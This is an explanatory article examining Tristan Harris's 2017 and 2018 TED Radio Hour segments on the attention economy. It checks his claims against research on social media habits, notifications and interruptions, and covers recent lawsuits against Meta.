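# Tristan Harris on NPR's TED Radio Hour, from attention to AI

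## Who Tristan Harris is and how TED Radio Hour presents him

Tristan Harris is an American technology ethicist and a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco that presses technology companies to build products around their users' interests. He became known for arguing that companies such as Facebook, YouTube and Snapchat compete for people's attention by exploiting human instincts, and that competition pushes them to do this whatever their staff intend. NPR, the American public radio network, broadcast that argument in October 2017 and May 2018 on *TED Radio Hour*, a weekly programme made with the conference organisation TED. Since 2023 Harris has applied much the same reasoning to companies that build artificial intelligence, including in a TED talk in April 2025.

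### From Apture to the Center for Humane Technology

Harris grew up in the San Francisco Bay Area and was a magician as a child. In Stanford eCorner's *The Persuadable Brain* (2017), he traces his later concerns to magic, which taught him early that one person can manipulate what another consciously experiences. He studied computer science at Stanford University and began a master's degree there. Before dropping out, he took a class with B. J. Fogg, who ran the university's Persuasive Technology Lab.

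In 2007 he started Apture, a company whose software let readers look things up without leaving the web page. He told the Stanford audience that his intentions were altruistic, but the business came to depend on keeping users looking at their screens and at his clients' content. Google bought the company in 2011 and Harris went to work there.

His first project at Google was Inbox, an email application. In February 2013 he sent a few colleagues a 141-slide presentation, "A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention". In it, he argued that Google, Apple and Facebook should feel an enormous responsibility for how much of their lives people spend on their phones. Colleagues passed it on until tens of thousands of employees had seen it. Harris became a design ethicist, a job he described in *How a handful of tech companies control billions of minds every day* (Harris, 2017) as studying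 how to steer people's thoughts ethically.

Accounts of his time at Google do not quite agree. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *How do you ethically steer the thoughts and actions of two billion* lists three years as design ethicist and a departure in 2016, while other biographies date his departure to December 2015. In the 2017 radio segment, NPR's *Tristan Harris*, he says he was there "for about a year", which presumably covers only his work on Inbox, since he left at least four years after the purchase of Apture.

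He left to work on Time Well Spent, a non-profit initiative that pursued reform through public advocacy, design standards, teaching and policy proposals. In 2018 he founded its successor, the Center for Humane Technology, with Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando. By 6 February of that year he was speaking as its head in NPR (2018), a news interview about a joint campaign with the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media. The interview was not part of *TED Radio Hour*, though NPR carried both in the same months. In October 2026 Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) still introduced him as the Center's co-founder, and also as "a leading AI safety advocate".

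### How the programme makes a segment

*TED Radio Hour* first aired in April 2012. Each episode has a theme and several guests, nearly all of them TED speakers, who each get a segment. Guy Raz became host in 2013 and had presented 155 episodes by November 2019, when NPR's *Manoush Zomorodi Will Be The New Host Of TED Radio Hour* (2019) announced his successor. Zomorodi, a journalist who had given a TED talk on boredom and the attention economy, took over in 2020 and still hosts the programme. She and Harris had both been guests on the May 2018 episode, NPR's *Attention Please*.

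The method has not changed much between the two hosts. NPR's *TED Radio Hour* describes the programme as "a series of TED Talks and original interviews". The producers cut together recorded passages from a talk and a new interview with the speaker. Zomorodi says in Ideastream's *Manoush Zomorodi Takes Over As Host Of NPR's TED Radio Hour* that the conversations make the programme special because they bring in the other ideas a speaker is thinking about. Each segment is produced separately by its own staff. Geiran credits two producers and two editors for a recent segment in *The philosopher trying to teach ethics to AI developers*.

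NPR's *Tristan Harris* (2018) mixes a new interview with clips from an older TED talk, sometimes without introducing them. In the interview, Raz asks Harris whether it is strange to think of attention as a commodity. After Harris answers, Raz says, "Here's more from Tristan Harris on the TED stage", so listeners can tell that the next clip, in which Harris likens his phone to a slot machine, comes from the talk. After a break the interview resumes, and Harris complains that people who tap "allow notifications" never really agreed to let engineers and supercomputers work out how to keep them coming back. His next words, "And that's what we're doing all the time", and a remark about bulldozing each other's attention come from the old talk, but no one introduces the clip.

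On the radio, "that" seems to refer to what app makers do to users, but in the talk, *How better tech could protect us from distraction*, it refers to a message from one colleague to another. Harris had just described Nancy, who is working on a document, and John, who remembers that he needs it and wrecks her concentration by messaging her. The figures that come next, on how long people take to refocus, therefore supported a point about colleagues interrupting each other. The radio edit makes them appear to support a point about companies interrupting their customers. Harris may well believe both points, but he made only the first with those words.

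The 2017 segment joins interview and talk in a similar way. Harris says in the interview that social media resembles a cult because it is hard to leave when all your friends are inside. A clip of the talk then begins, "So I'm here today because the costs are so obvious." In the talk, that sentence came after a passage about advertisers who target lies at the people most likely to believe them. NPR's transcript marks the start of the clip, but Raz does not announce it.

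The programme is open with its audience about mixing talks with interviews, and the cuts make a twelve-minute segment easier to follow. (WBUR's *Tristan Harris* lists the 2017 segment at 12 minutes 26 seconds.) But a quotation from *TED Radio Hour* needs the date of the recording as well as the date of the broadcast. Even the interviews can be older than the broadcast, since the programme sometimes returns to its archive, as Zomorodi did for NPR's *Prophets of Technology* (2025).

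The format also limits how much Harris's argument is tested, because he and Raz are the only speakers in either segment and no researcher or company responds. Raz is a sympathetic host and presents Harris as an insider who changed his mind. In 2018 he tells listeners that Harris had worked at Google "creating the very things that try to compete for our attention". He doesn't mention that Harris's job there was partly to question such things. In 2017 Raz does raise the companies' defence, that people choose these products and that businesses have always sought attention, and Harris rejects it. But Raz also offers the comparison with tobacco companies himself. The 2018 conversation contains no comparable challenge.

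### The two broadcasts and the talks behind them

| Broadcast | Episode | Segment | Source of the clips | Age of the clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 October 2017 | "Manipulation", part 1 | "Do Our Devices Control More Than We Think?" | TED2017 conference, April 2017 | About six months |
| 25 May 2018 | "Attention Please", part 4 | "What Is The Cost Of Infinite Distractions?" | TEDxBrussels, December 2014 | About three and a half years |

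The 2018 clips come from the older talk, given in Brussels. The passages on slot machines and refocusing match that talk's transcript almost word for word, and neither occurs in the TED2017 talk. The Center for Humane Technology's *In the Press* lists the Brussels talk under 21 December 2014, but that may be the day the video appeared, in which case Harris spoke somewhat earlier.

Raz's phrase "on the TED stage" is also imprecise. Local organisers run TEDx events under licence from TED, and according to the video's description, they produced this one independently of the TED conferences.

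The age of the Brussels talk matters because Harris's position later changed. In December 2014 he was still a Google employee, asking fellow designers to help people interrupt each other less. By May 2018 he ran a campaigning organisation and was warning that the technology threatened people's capacity to think and choose at all. A listener who takes the segment as one statement will miss that change, and may also assume the workplace findings are recent, when they were already some years old in 2014. Harris helps prevent the second mistake by saying in the new interview that he thinks the study behind his figures dates from 2008.

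### The attention economy and persuasive design

Much of what Harris says in both segments depends on two terms. One is the attention economy, the market in which companies earn money by holding users' attention, mostly by selling advertising. A social network or video site typically charges its users nothing and sells advertisers the chance to appear in front of them, so the longer users stay, the more advertising it can sell. Because users' time is limited, one company's gain tends to be another's loss, and NPR describes the companies as "caught in a zero-sum race for our finite attention".

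Persuasive design means building a product's features to change what its users do. For example, when a video site plays the next video automatically, viewers have to decide to stop rather than decide to continue. The influence can also be welcome, as with an alarm clock that wakes its owner at the time they set. Harris judges persuasion by whether the persuader and the person persuaded want the same thing, and he objects that advertising in the attention economy gives companies a goal of their own.

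It does not follow that a company must act on that goal. A firm could decide to leave people alone, and some of its staff might prefer it. Harris's answer is that rivals would punish the firm for its restraint. This is a claim about a race to the bottom, a competition in which each party gains by lowering a standard though all would be better off if none did. (His own variant, the "race to the bottom of the brainstem", adds that the companies get lower by appealing to ever more basic instincts.)

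### A race to the bottom between two firms

An example with invented numbers shows how such a race works. Two firms run competing apps, and each must choose between restraint (such as a feed that ends and few notifications) and aggression (every trick its designers know). The numbers are profits, with the first firm's listed first.

| | Second firm restrained | Second firm aggressive |
|---|---|---|
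| First firm restrained | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First firm aggressive | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the first firm's rival shows restraint, the firm earns 3 by doing the same and 4 by turning aggressive, because it draws users away. If its rival is aggressive, the firm earns 1 by holding back and 2 by joining in. Aggression therefore earns the firm 1 more whatever its rival does. The second firm faces the same choice, so both turn aggressive and earn 2 each, when mutual restraint would have earned them 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

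Good intentions do not help much here. Even if both chief executives sincerely want to end up at 3 and 3 and promise each other restraint, the promise doesn't change any number in the table, and each firm still gains 1 by breaking it.

An enforceable rule changes the payoffs. If a regulator catches every aggressive firm and fines it 2, a firm that is aggressive against a restrained rival earns 4 minus 2, or 2, which is less than the 3 it would earn through restraint. Against an aggressive rival, aggression earns 2 minus 2, or 0, while restraint still earns 1. Restraint is now the better choice in both cases, so both firms earn 3 and neither pays the fine. Any certain fine above 1 has this effect, because aggression gains a firm only 1. If the regulator catches only some offenders, the average penalty must exceed 1. A fine of 2 that falls on four in ten offenders averages 0.8, so aggression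 is still the better choice.

Firms that compete year after year can also stay restrained without a regulator. Suppose each firm holds back until the other turns aggressive, and then retaliates permanently. Cheating gains a firm 1 this year but loses it 1 in every later year, so restraint can last if each firm values next year's profit at least half as highly as this year's. Each firm must also be able to see what the other is doing, and restraint gets harder to maintain as more firms enter the market.

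The example also shows that NPR's word "zero-sum" is only partly accurate. In a strictly zero-sum contest, one side's gain equals the other's loss, so both cannot end up worse off. Here the firms' combined profits are 6 if both show restraint and 4 if both are aggressive. The hours they fight over may be fixed, but the fight itself reduces profits, for example through engineers' salaries and annoyed users. When both firms escalate, they take these losses and still divide the same hours as before.

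Real companies may face different numbers. If aggressive design takes hours from sleep or from friends, the total grows, and two aggressive firms might earn 3.5 each instead of 2. Harris quoted the chief executive of Netflix as saying that sleep is one of its competitors. Aggression would still be each firm's best choice, but the firms would be better off for it and the loss would fall on their users, whose interests the table leaves out. A rule could still protect those users, but the companies would have good reason to oppose it, whereas firms stuck at 2 each should welcome one.

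## The 2017 segment: how companies compete to steer attention

In NPR's October 2017 segment *Do Our Devices Control More Than We Think?*, Harris argues that the race for attention has given a small number of designers power over what billions of people think about. Raz asks whether anyone who uses a smartphone or the internet is a victim of manipulation. Harris replies that they are by definition, because thoughts and choices "that were not authored by us" reach people from the screen and keep guiding them after they put the phone away.

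By that definition, newspapers manipulate their readers too. Harris addresses this later in the interview, when he lists what older media lacked. People have their phones with them from waking to falling asleep, the phones show them what their friends are doing without them, and the software learns from every click what will keep them using it.

Some of the figures he gives are too high. He says two billion people use Facebook and 1.5 billion use YouTube every day, but in 2017 the companies reported those as monthly totals. He also says people check their phones 150 times a day, whereas *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) cites estimates of 50 to 80 for Americans.

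### From the control room to the brainstem

Harris starts with how few people make the decisions. On the radio, he describes them as engineers and designers in California, mostly aged 20 to 35. In the TED talk behind the segment, he pictures a hundred people in a control room, hunched over dials that shape the thoughts and feelings of a billion others. When they send a notification, they "schedule" a little time that the recipient had not meant to spend.

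The people who steer users' attention also have a financial motive, because the attention economy holds them accountable for little besides the attention they capture. Harris gives an example of how companies compete. YouTube plays the next video automatically and gains a little of everyone's time. Netflix sees its share shrinking and does the same with the next episode. Facebook, losing time to both, starts the videos in its news feed before anyone clicks on them.

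Harris tells the autoplay example partly as a thought experiment, and the companies actually adopted the feature in a different order. Netflix introduced it in 2012 and Facebook in 2013, while YouTube made it standard only in 2015. They may well have copied each other in that order, though the dates alone don't prove it. The radio clip leaves out the example and begins with the next sentence of the talk, "The internet is not evolving at random", so listeners heard the conclusion without the one case of companies matching each other's techniques.

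In the last step, companies compete by appealing to instincts that people find hard to resist. The broadcast example is Snapstreaks, a Snapchat feature that counts how many days in a row two friends have exchanged messages. A teenager who has reached 150 days does not want to lose the count. Harris says teenagers send photographs of walls to keep as many as 30 streaks going, and give friends their passwords when they go on holiday. He says this has "been shown" but names no study. The talk also gives the example of outrage, which the radio edit omits. People don't choose outrage, and once they feel it they want to share it, so a feed tuned for attention will favour it even if nobody at Facebook intends that.

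Harris calls this descent the "race to the bottom of the brainstem". On *TED Radio Hour*, the phrase is heard only in the TED clip, not in his conversation with Raz. It was about a year old by then. Bianca Bosker quoted it in a profile of Harris for the November 2016 issue of The Atlantic, whose text appears in getAbstract's *The Binge Breaker*. Harris explained it on television on 9 April 2017, in CBS News' *What is "brain hacking"?* (2017), saying that a company wins if it goes lower on the brainstem to get people using its product. The interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked whether he meant primitive emotions such as fear, anxiety and loneliness, and Harris agreed. The anatomy is a metaphor, since the brainstem mainly regulates functions such as breathing, heartbeat and wakefulness.

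The weakest step in the argument is the last one, that companies must sink lower to match their rivals. They could also compete by making better things to watch. Chris Anderson, the head of TED, raised this with Harris on stage, suggesting that perhaps all these design decisions had simply made the world more interesting than ever. Harris answered that even perfect video recommendations would only keep people hooked more effectively, and that YouTube ought to know something about, say, falling asleep. This objection concerns how long people watch, so it would apply equally to excellent videos. Harris illustrates the claim with Snapstreaks and outrage, but he doesn't compare these with companies that tried to win attention through quality. Facebook told Bosker that it focused on the quality of people's experience, not the time they spent, and that it surveyed users daily to check.

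Harris ends the talk by asking for three changes, which the segment leaves out. People should accept that they are persuadable and protect themselves. Companies should answer to their users, even if that means questioning advertising as a business model. Designers should start a "renaissance" in which, for example, Facebook could help a lonely user whose friend has cancelled dinner find company for the evening instead of something to scroll through. By Harris's account of the race for attention, self-protection and better design will not be enough, because a company that sends its users out to dinner loses their time to a rival that does not. Only the second change, making companies answer to their users, alters what they gain by holding back from that race.

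### Testing the word "control"

Both the segment and the talk have "control" in their titles. If companies controlled their users' minds, they could decide what people do, whereas influence only makes some choices more likely. The best experiments test the narrower claim that people spend more time on social media than they would choose for themselves in advance.

In 2020 Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. Each installed an app that recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The economists randomly assigned two treatments, one of which was a payment of $2.50 for every hour by which participants cut their use over three weeks. The group offered this payment cut its use by an average of 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent, for about $2.33 a day. Using social media less also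 weakened the habit. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less.

The other treatment tested self-control by letting participants set daily limits for each app. The limits took effect the next day, and most participants could not override them on the spot. Although they were not paid to set limits, 78 percent set ones that constrained their use and kept them to the end. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. Participants were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three weeks' access to the tool, which makes sense only for people who expect to break their own resolutions.

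Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results to estimate the full effect. Using the apps today increases the desire to use them tomorrow, so removing the excess permanently would reduce use by more than a short experiment can show. They estimated the total at 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent of all use. The model assumes, among other things, that demand is linear and that habits fade at a constant rate.

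So people would still spend roughly two thirds as much time on these apps if they had perfect self-control, which makes "control" hard to defend as a description of the average user. But the effect varies widely between people. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. Harris's language is less of an exaggeration for that second group.

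Because the experiment left the apps unchanged, the 31 percent figure can't separate the effect of their design from the weak self-control people bring to any pleasant pastime. It also leaves out any influence on what people think about, which is the larger part of Harris's claim. The participants were volunteers with an average age of 34, so the results are weak evidence about the teenagers in his Snapchat example. Short videos have also spread widely since the experiment in 2020. When the economists reweighted the sample to resemble American adults, the estimated effect grew. Gentzkow disclosed in the paper that he has done litigation consulting for clients including Facebook.

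Using social media less makes people feel slightly better. The payments raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because participants could concentrate better, while changes in happiness, anxiety and depression were too small to distinguish from chance. The brief compares this with two studies in which people left a platform altogether. Four weeks without Facebook also produced a gain of 0.09 in a 2020 study, and five additional weeks without Facebook or Instagram produced about 0.05 in a 2025 study. An improvement of 0.09 is a quarter to two fifths of what psychological interventions such as self-help or individual therapy achieve. These effects are real but small compared with the "existential threat" Harris describes, though his claim rests more on what the technology does to elections and public debate.

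### The objection that users choose

In the segment, Raz tells Harris that companies would say "these are choices people make". Others have defended the companies more forcefully. Nir Eyal, who wrote a guide to building habit-forming products, told Bosker that forbidding these techniques would mean forbidding products that are fun to use, and that every older generation complains about new technology before people adapt. Gabe Zichermann, a consultant who helps companies make their products more engaging, told CBS News that asking companies to be less good at their work was "a ridiculous ask". He added that the same methods get people to exercise.

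The experiment gives these critics some support. About 42 percent of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones, and only 19 percent thought the phone made their lives worse. People in the control group predicted their future use fairly accurately, underestimating it by 6 minutes a day, or 4 percent.

Harris's reply on the radio, that leaving social media is like leaving a cult, is more about people's friends than their willpower. A teenager whose classmates arrange everything on Snapchat will miss the parties if they delete it. Later research supports his point. Allcott and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Leonardo Bursztyn and others, in which users valued social media when asked only about their own access, but its overall value turned negative once the researchers counted the harm to people who stay off it. Some users wish a platform did not exist but still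 use it because everyone else does. Eyal's argument about fun does not address this problem, since people may each choose sensibly and still all end up worse off.

In February 2018 Harris gave a different answer in a news interview, NPR's *Former Google Executive Warns Smartphones Keep Us Hooked*. When Steve Inskeep suggested that people are still making a choice, Harris recalled his childhood magic tricks. A magician lets someone pick red or black, then a number or a face card, and knows all along which card they will end up with. Harris said products likewise offer menus where every option leads to "more time on the screen". App makers can't be as certain as a magician of what people will do, and anyone can put the phone down. But the limit-setting experiment supports a milder claim, that design can change what people do even when they choose freely. When the economists gave participants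 a tool for setting limits and guided them through setting it up, use fell by 16 percent.

In practice, Harris and Eyal differ over which features deserve blame. Under the 2026 brief's test, a feature is addictive if people deciding in advance would rather not have it, even though they use it in the moment, and merely engaging if they would welcome it. Autoplay might be addictive for one viewer and merely engaging for another. The economists say more research on this distinction would help policymakers and courts.

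### Screen-time tools and lawsuits

Harris told Inskeep that phone makers such as Apple and Samsung were "perhaps our only hope", because they sell devices and do not depend on attention. But in January 2017 Apple had rejected an app that made users wait 12 seconds before opening social media. According to Ramsay Brown, the app's co-creator, Apple said it would not distribute anything that encouraged people to use their iPhones less. In 2018, though, Apple introduced Screen Time and Google introduced Digital Wellbeing, which show people how long they spend on each app and let them set limits.

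These tools are weaker than the one in the experiment. Users can generally override a limit immediately, and few set one, partly because the option is deep in a settings menu. In 2019 Senator Josh Hawley proposed a law that would have set a default limit of 30 minutes of social media a day and banned autoplay and infinite scroll, but Congress did not pass it.

Courts have since put more pressure on the companies. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, in the first of thousands of social media addiction cases to reach trial. According to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), a judge declined to overturn the verdict in June. Meta appealed in July. In August a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $567 million over harms to young people, the Associated Press reported in *Court orders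 Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

Meta settled the largest case on 26 August, eight days after opening statements in a federal trial in California. It agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to resolve the claims of 47 states, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) puts Meta's settlements with nearly every state and territory at up to $18 billion. The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people, and a settlement does not decide whether they did.

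A settlement with Meta also binds only Meta. As in the two-firm example, one firm must show restraint while its rivals remain free to take its users, unless fear of the lawsuits against them leads them to make the same changes. A law can avoid this problem by covering every platform. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, for instance, bars all of them from showing algorithmically selected feeds to under-18s without a parent's consent.

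Jury selection in a second Los Angeles trial began on 28 October. The plaintiffs, aged 16 and 18, blame features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for habits they say began with YouTube as early as age 3. TikTok, YouTube and Meta had settled with both of them by 30 October, which left Snap, the maker of Snapchat, as the only defendant.

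## The 2018 segment: what constant interruption costs

In October 2017 Harris talked mainly about who steers people's attention. In "What Is The Cost Of Infinite Distractions?", which NPR broadcast in May 2018, he discussed what people lose when products compete for their attention all day. He told Raz that treating attention as a commodity is dehumanising, because attention "is just consciousness" and selling it means selling the core of human experience.

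Harris's complaint has some merit, even though advertisers don't literally buy anyone's consciousness, because the units of a commodity are interchangeable. A company earns the same money from a minute spent reading an old friend's message as from a minute of scrolling that the user later regrets, if both carry the same advertisements. A company that counts only minutes can't distinguish between them.

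### The phone as a slot machine

Harris's best-known comparison comes from the clip of his 2014 talk. Slot machines, he says, make more money in the United States than "movies, game parks and baseball combined", although people play them with coins. He calls his phone a slot machine because every time he checks his email or scrolls a news feed, he is playing to see what he will get. He says he still gets "sucked into it", even though he is a designer and knows how the psychology works.

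He gives no source for the revenue claim, but it is plausible for 2014 if "movies" means cinema tickets. American cinemas took in roughly $10 billion that year, Major League Baseball about $9 billion and theme parks less than $20 billion. Casinos, including tribal ones, won more than $60 billion from gamblers, mostly through slot machines. Including home video and streaming would probably reverse the ranking. Either way, slot machine revenue is not evidence that phones work like slot machines.

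The evidence for that has to come from psychology. A variable reward is one that comes unpredictably. B. F. Skinner found that a pigeon fed at fixed times learns to wait, whereas one fed at unpredictable times pecks steadily. A phone that might show something good at any moment could encourage steady checking in the same way.

The comparison fits some uses of a phone better than others. A slot machine pays out after an unpredictable number of plays, so someone who plays twice as fast wins twice as often. Email arrives at unpredictable times. If ten messages come in during a day, a person who checks a hundred times finds the same ten as a person who checks five times. Animals keep responding under both patterns, but they respond much faster under the slot machine's pattern. A social media feed is closer to a slot machine than email is, because each swipe brings up new posts that may or may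 not be interesting.

If unpredictable timing makes people check, a timetable should make them check less. Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) tested this on 237 smartphone owners in India in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*. For two weeks, an app delivered each person's notifications as usual, hourly, three times a day or never, by random assignment. People who got three deliveries a day unlocked their phones about a third less often than those with normal notifications. Hourly deliveries were just as predictable, but people who got them unlocked their phones only 13 percent less often, a difference that could easily be chance. The number of deliveries therefore seems to matter at least as much as their predictability. The result for three deliveries is also tentative, because the overall difference in unlocks among the four groups fell just short of statistical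 significance.

### Alarm clocks, notifications and defaults

Harris accepts that people have some choice about distraction. Anyone who finds casinos too tempting can decide not to drive to Las Vegas. But on a phone, he says, the casinos sit right next to the alarm clock, so a person who only wants to turn off the alarm has to walk past them. He also thinks people consent to alarms and notifications differently, because they choose when an alarm will interrupt them but, once they allow notifications, let the company decide what to send and when.

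People can withdraw that permission in the settings, so the argument depends on whether they know what they have agreed to, and many apparently don't. When Fitz and colleagues asked participants how many notifications they received, they guessed far fewer than the app had recorded. Participants wanted only about half as many as they thought they were getting.

Harris would change the default, the setting a product has unless the user changes it. Many users never do, so whoever picks the default decides for them. Harris asks Raz to imagine a lever that controls the phones of two billion people. It could interrupt them at random every one to 15 minutes, or once a day at 5 p.m. "except if there's something extraordinarily important". He expects anyone setting a default for so many people would choose the daily delivery.

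The exception is harder to design than the rule because the phone has to identify important messages. In WNYC's *What Is Our Attention Actually Worth?*, Harris suggested that people assign a level of importance to every chat they send. This could work among considerate colleagues, but a company competing for attention would have an incentive to mark its notifications as urgent unless the phone's maker punished it for doing so.

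### What Gloria Mark measured

In the clip from the talk, Harris says people take about 23 minutes to refocus after an interruption, and that they interrupt themselves about every three and a half minutes. He credits Gloria Mark, a professor of informatics at the University of California, Irvine, together with research at Microsoft. In the new interview, he says he thinks the study took place at NASA in 2008.

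Mark explained the 23-minute figure in an interview with Gallup. Her team had followed 36 office workers, including managers, financial analysts and software developers, for three days and timed everything they did to the second. The workers returned to 82 percent of interrupted work the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds. In between, they usually worked on about two other tasks.

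The figure therefore measures how long people took to return to a task, including the interruption and anything else they did in the meantime. Harris presents it as the time they need to recover their concentration, but an analyst who takes a call, deals with two other jobs and then reopens a report may have concentrated well throughout.

Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005), in *No Task Left Behind?*, reported a similar average of 25 minutes and 26 seconds. (The third author is Justin Harris, not Tristan.) They observed 24 workers at a company that provided computing and accounting services to bond managers. The standard deviation was almost 55 minutes, more than twice the average, so a few very long gaps must have pulled the average up, and a typical gap was probably much shorter. The workers did find some interruptions disruptive. One said he forgot what he had been testing and sometimes tested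 the same thing again.

The claim about self-interruption is further off. The closest figure Mark gave Gallup is three minutes and five seconds, the average time people spent on one activity, such as a phone call or a document, before they switched or someone interrupted them. People caused only 44 percent of the interruptions themselves, so even if every change of activity counted as an interruption, they would have interrupted themselves about every seven minutes. The 2005 paper counts only interruptions that took people away from a whole project or job, and its figures imply one self-interruption roughly every 37 minutes of work. Some of these may have been useful, since Mark and colleagues suggest that analysts sometimes leave a hard problem to let it incubate.

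Harris also seems to have merged this research with a separate study of NASA engineers. Mark told Gallup that 17 engineers who designed a spacecraft together in one room cut the time needed from six months to nine hours, partly because they caught each other's mistakes immediately. Their example suggests that colleagues who can interrupt each other sometimes work much faster, which is nearly the opposite of Harris's point. Similarly, the office workers Mark studied welcomed interruptions about the job they were doing and resented those about something else.

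The year 2008 fits a third study by Mark, a laboratory experiment on whether interruptions slow people down. For *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke asked 48 people, mostly German university students, to play a human resources manager answering emails after a holiday. In two of the three rounds, a "supervisor" interrupted them about every two minutes by telephone or instant message. Participants took 22.8 minutes to answer the emails without interruptions and about 20.5 minutes with them, not counting the time spent on the interruptions themselves. When interrupted, they wrote slightly shorter emails but made no more mistakes and were just as polite.

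The interrupted participants worked about 10 percent faster, but they were also more stressed. They rated their stress at about 9.3 on a 20-point scale, compared with 6.9 without interruptions. They also felt more frustrated and had to make more effort. Mark and colleagues think people speed up to compensate for the time they expect to lose, but could not tell whether anyone can keep this up for longer than a short session.

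Interruptions are also less likely to disrupt routine email than more exacting work. *Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam* describes an experiment in which interruptions of 2.8 seconds increased errors in a task whose steps had to follow a set order. Harris would have had stronger evidence if he had talked about stress and mistakes instead of 23 lost minutes. He would still have needed newer evidence about phones, because the office study came out two years before the first iPhone, and the interruptions came from colleagues, desk telephones and email.

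### Grey screens, batched notifications and blocked internet

When Raz asks for solutions, Harris mentions turning the phone's screen grey, which Raz has tried. Harris guesses that grey home screens would reduce addictiveness by "probably about 15 percent". Addictiveness has no agreed unit, so researchers have mostly measured screen time. The psychologist Alex Holte found that screen time fell by 39 minutes a day among about 220 students, according to the University of Cincinnati's *UC Blue Ash professor publishes research about reducing smartphone usage* (2022). *Is life brighter when your phone is not?* (2024) reports a drop of 20 minutes among 84 people who used their phones normally for one week and in grey for the next.

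*Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025) puts the average user's screen time at 4.6 hours a day. The two reductions are about 14 and 7 percent of that, so Harris's guess is a little high but reasonable. However, the 84 people unlocked their phones as often as before. They put the phone down sooner but still felt the urge to look, which is what the slot-machine comparison is meant to explain.

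That study had no control group, so taking part may itself have changed people's behaviour. *Digital Strategies for Screen Time Reduction* (Zimmermann and Sobolev, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 112 people. Screen time fell immediately among those with grey screens, compared with a group that only tracked its use, but the researchers found no immediate improvement in well-being or academic performance.

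Harris also suggested delivering notifications once a day, which falls between two schedules that Fitz and colleagues tested. People who got three deliveries a day said they were more attentive, less stressed and in a better mood (5.8 on a seven-point scale, against 5.4 with normal notifications), but they also worried more about missing something. People who got no notifications were more anxious than the control group and no more attentive. Harris had described this problem in his talk, saying people are either connected and distracted or disconnected and afraid of missing out.

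Delivering notifications once a day could bring the benefits seen with three deliveries a day or the anxiety seen with none. The trial may overstate how hard this would be if it were the default, because participants' friends and employers still expected quick replies. If every phone held messages until 5 p.m., people would presumably stop expecting replies before then. The evidence is also limited because four in five participants were men and almost a third of those who started did not finish. Some of the differences may be due to chance, since the researchers compared more than two dozen outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests.

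In a more drastic experiment, Castelo and colleagues recruited 467 people who agreed to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks while keeping calls, text messages and the internet on other devices. Half were to start at once, and the rest were to start two weeks later, serving as a control group until then. Among the early starters, average screen time fell from 314 to 161 minutes a day. Their well-being, mental health and performance on a test of sustained attention all improved, while the control group's did not change until it started the block.

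The improvement in attention was about as large as the decline that comes with ten years of ageing. The standardised effects were 0.23 for attention, 0.45 for well-being and 0.56 for mental health. The well-being figure is not directly comparable with the 0.09 that Allcott and colleagues found when they paid people to use social media less, although it is five times as large. Castelo and colleagues divided the average change by how much individual changes varied, whereas the usual measure divides it by how much people differ from one another.

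Most participants did not keep to the plan. Only 266 set up the blocking app, and 119, about a quarter of those who had agreed, kept the block on for at least ten of the 14 days. Yet the average improvement was almost as large when everyone was counted as when only those 119 were. Partial blocking may have been enough, or some people may have felt better because they expected to. Expectation is less likely to explain the results of the attention test, which measured accuracy rather than how people felt. About a third of the original group did not complete all three surveys, and those who did had better mental health at the start.

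Cutting down on smartphone use may help for longer than giving it up. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a seven-day German trial in which some participants gave up their smartphones and others used them for an hour less a day. Both groups felt better, but four months later the benefits were stronger and more stable among those who had only cut down. Participants reported their own phone use, which people tend to do inaccurately. Still, the result is consistent with Harris's wish for something between constant connection and none.

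### From distracted people to a distracted society

Raz then asks what will happen if nothing changes. Harris recalls meeting people from security agencies at a conference, where someone told him, "I'm so hooked by this stuff". He had always assumed that people working on national security, climate change or inequality were immune. If they aren't, he argues, the damage spreads to everything else, because every decision depends on somebody's ability to think and choose. He calls this a threat that "we can't survive" unless we change course.

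The trials give moderate support to the claim that phones distract individuals and that some people feel and concentrate better with less access to them. For the claim about society to hold, distraction must also make officials and voters decide worse, and their mistakes must survive the procedures through which groups decide. None of these experiments measured either effect. Doing slightly better on a two-week attention test does not make someone a better judge of climate policy, and Harris's evidence about the people in charge comes from one conversation.

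A group can decide correctly even when its members are often wrong. Suppose 1,001 people vote on a question, and each independently has a 55 percent chance of being right. The majority will be right about 99.9 percent of the time. If distraction lowers each person's chance to 53 percent, the majority will still be right about 97 percent of the time. The loss is serious if people were already close to guessing, since at 51 percent the majority is right only about 74 percent of the time. It is also serious if people all make the same mistake, because their errors don't cancel out.

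Shared mistakes are more likely to come from what people see on their phones than from how often the phones buzz. Harris moves between the two when he includes "agreeing on what the truth is" among the things at risk. A feed that shows millions of people the same falsehood could damage an election even if it never interrupted anyone. Mark's research and the notification trials concern only interruption, so they can't support Harris's warning about truth and elections.

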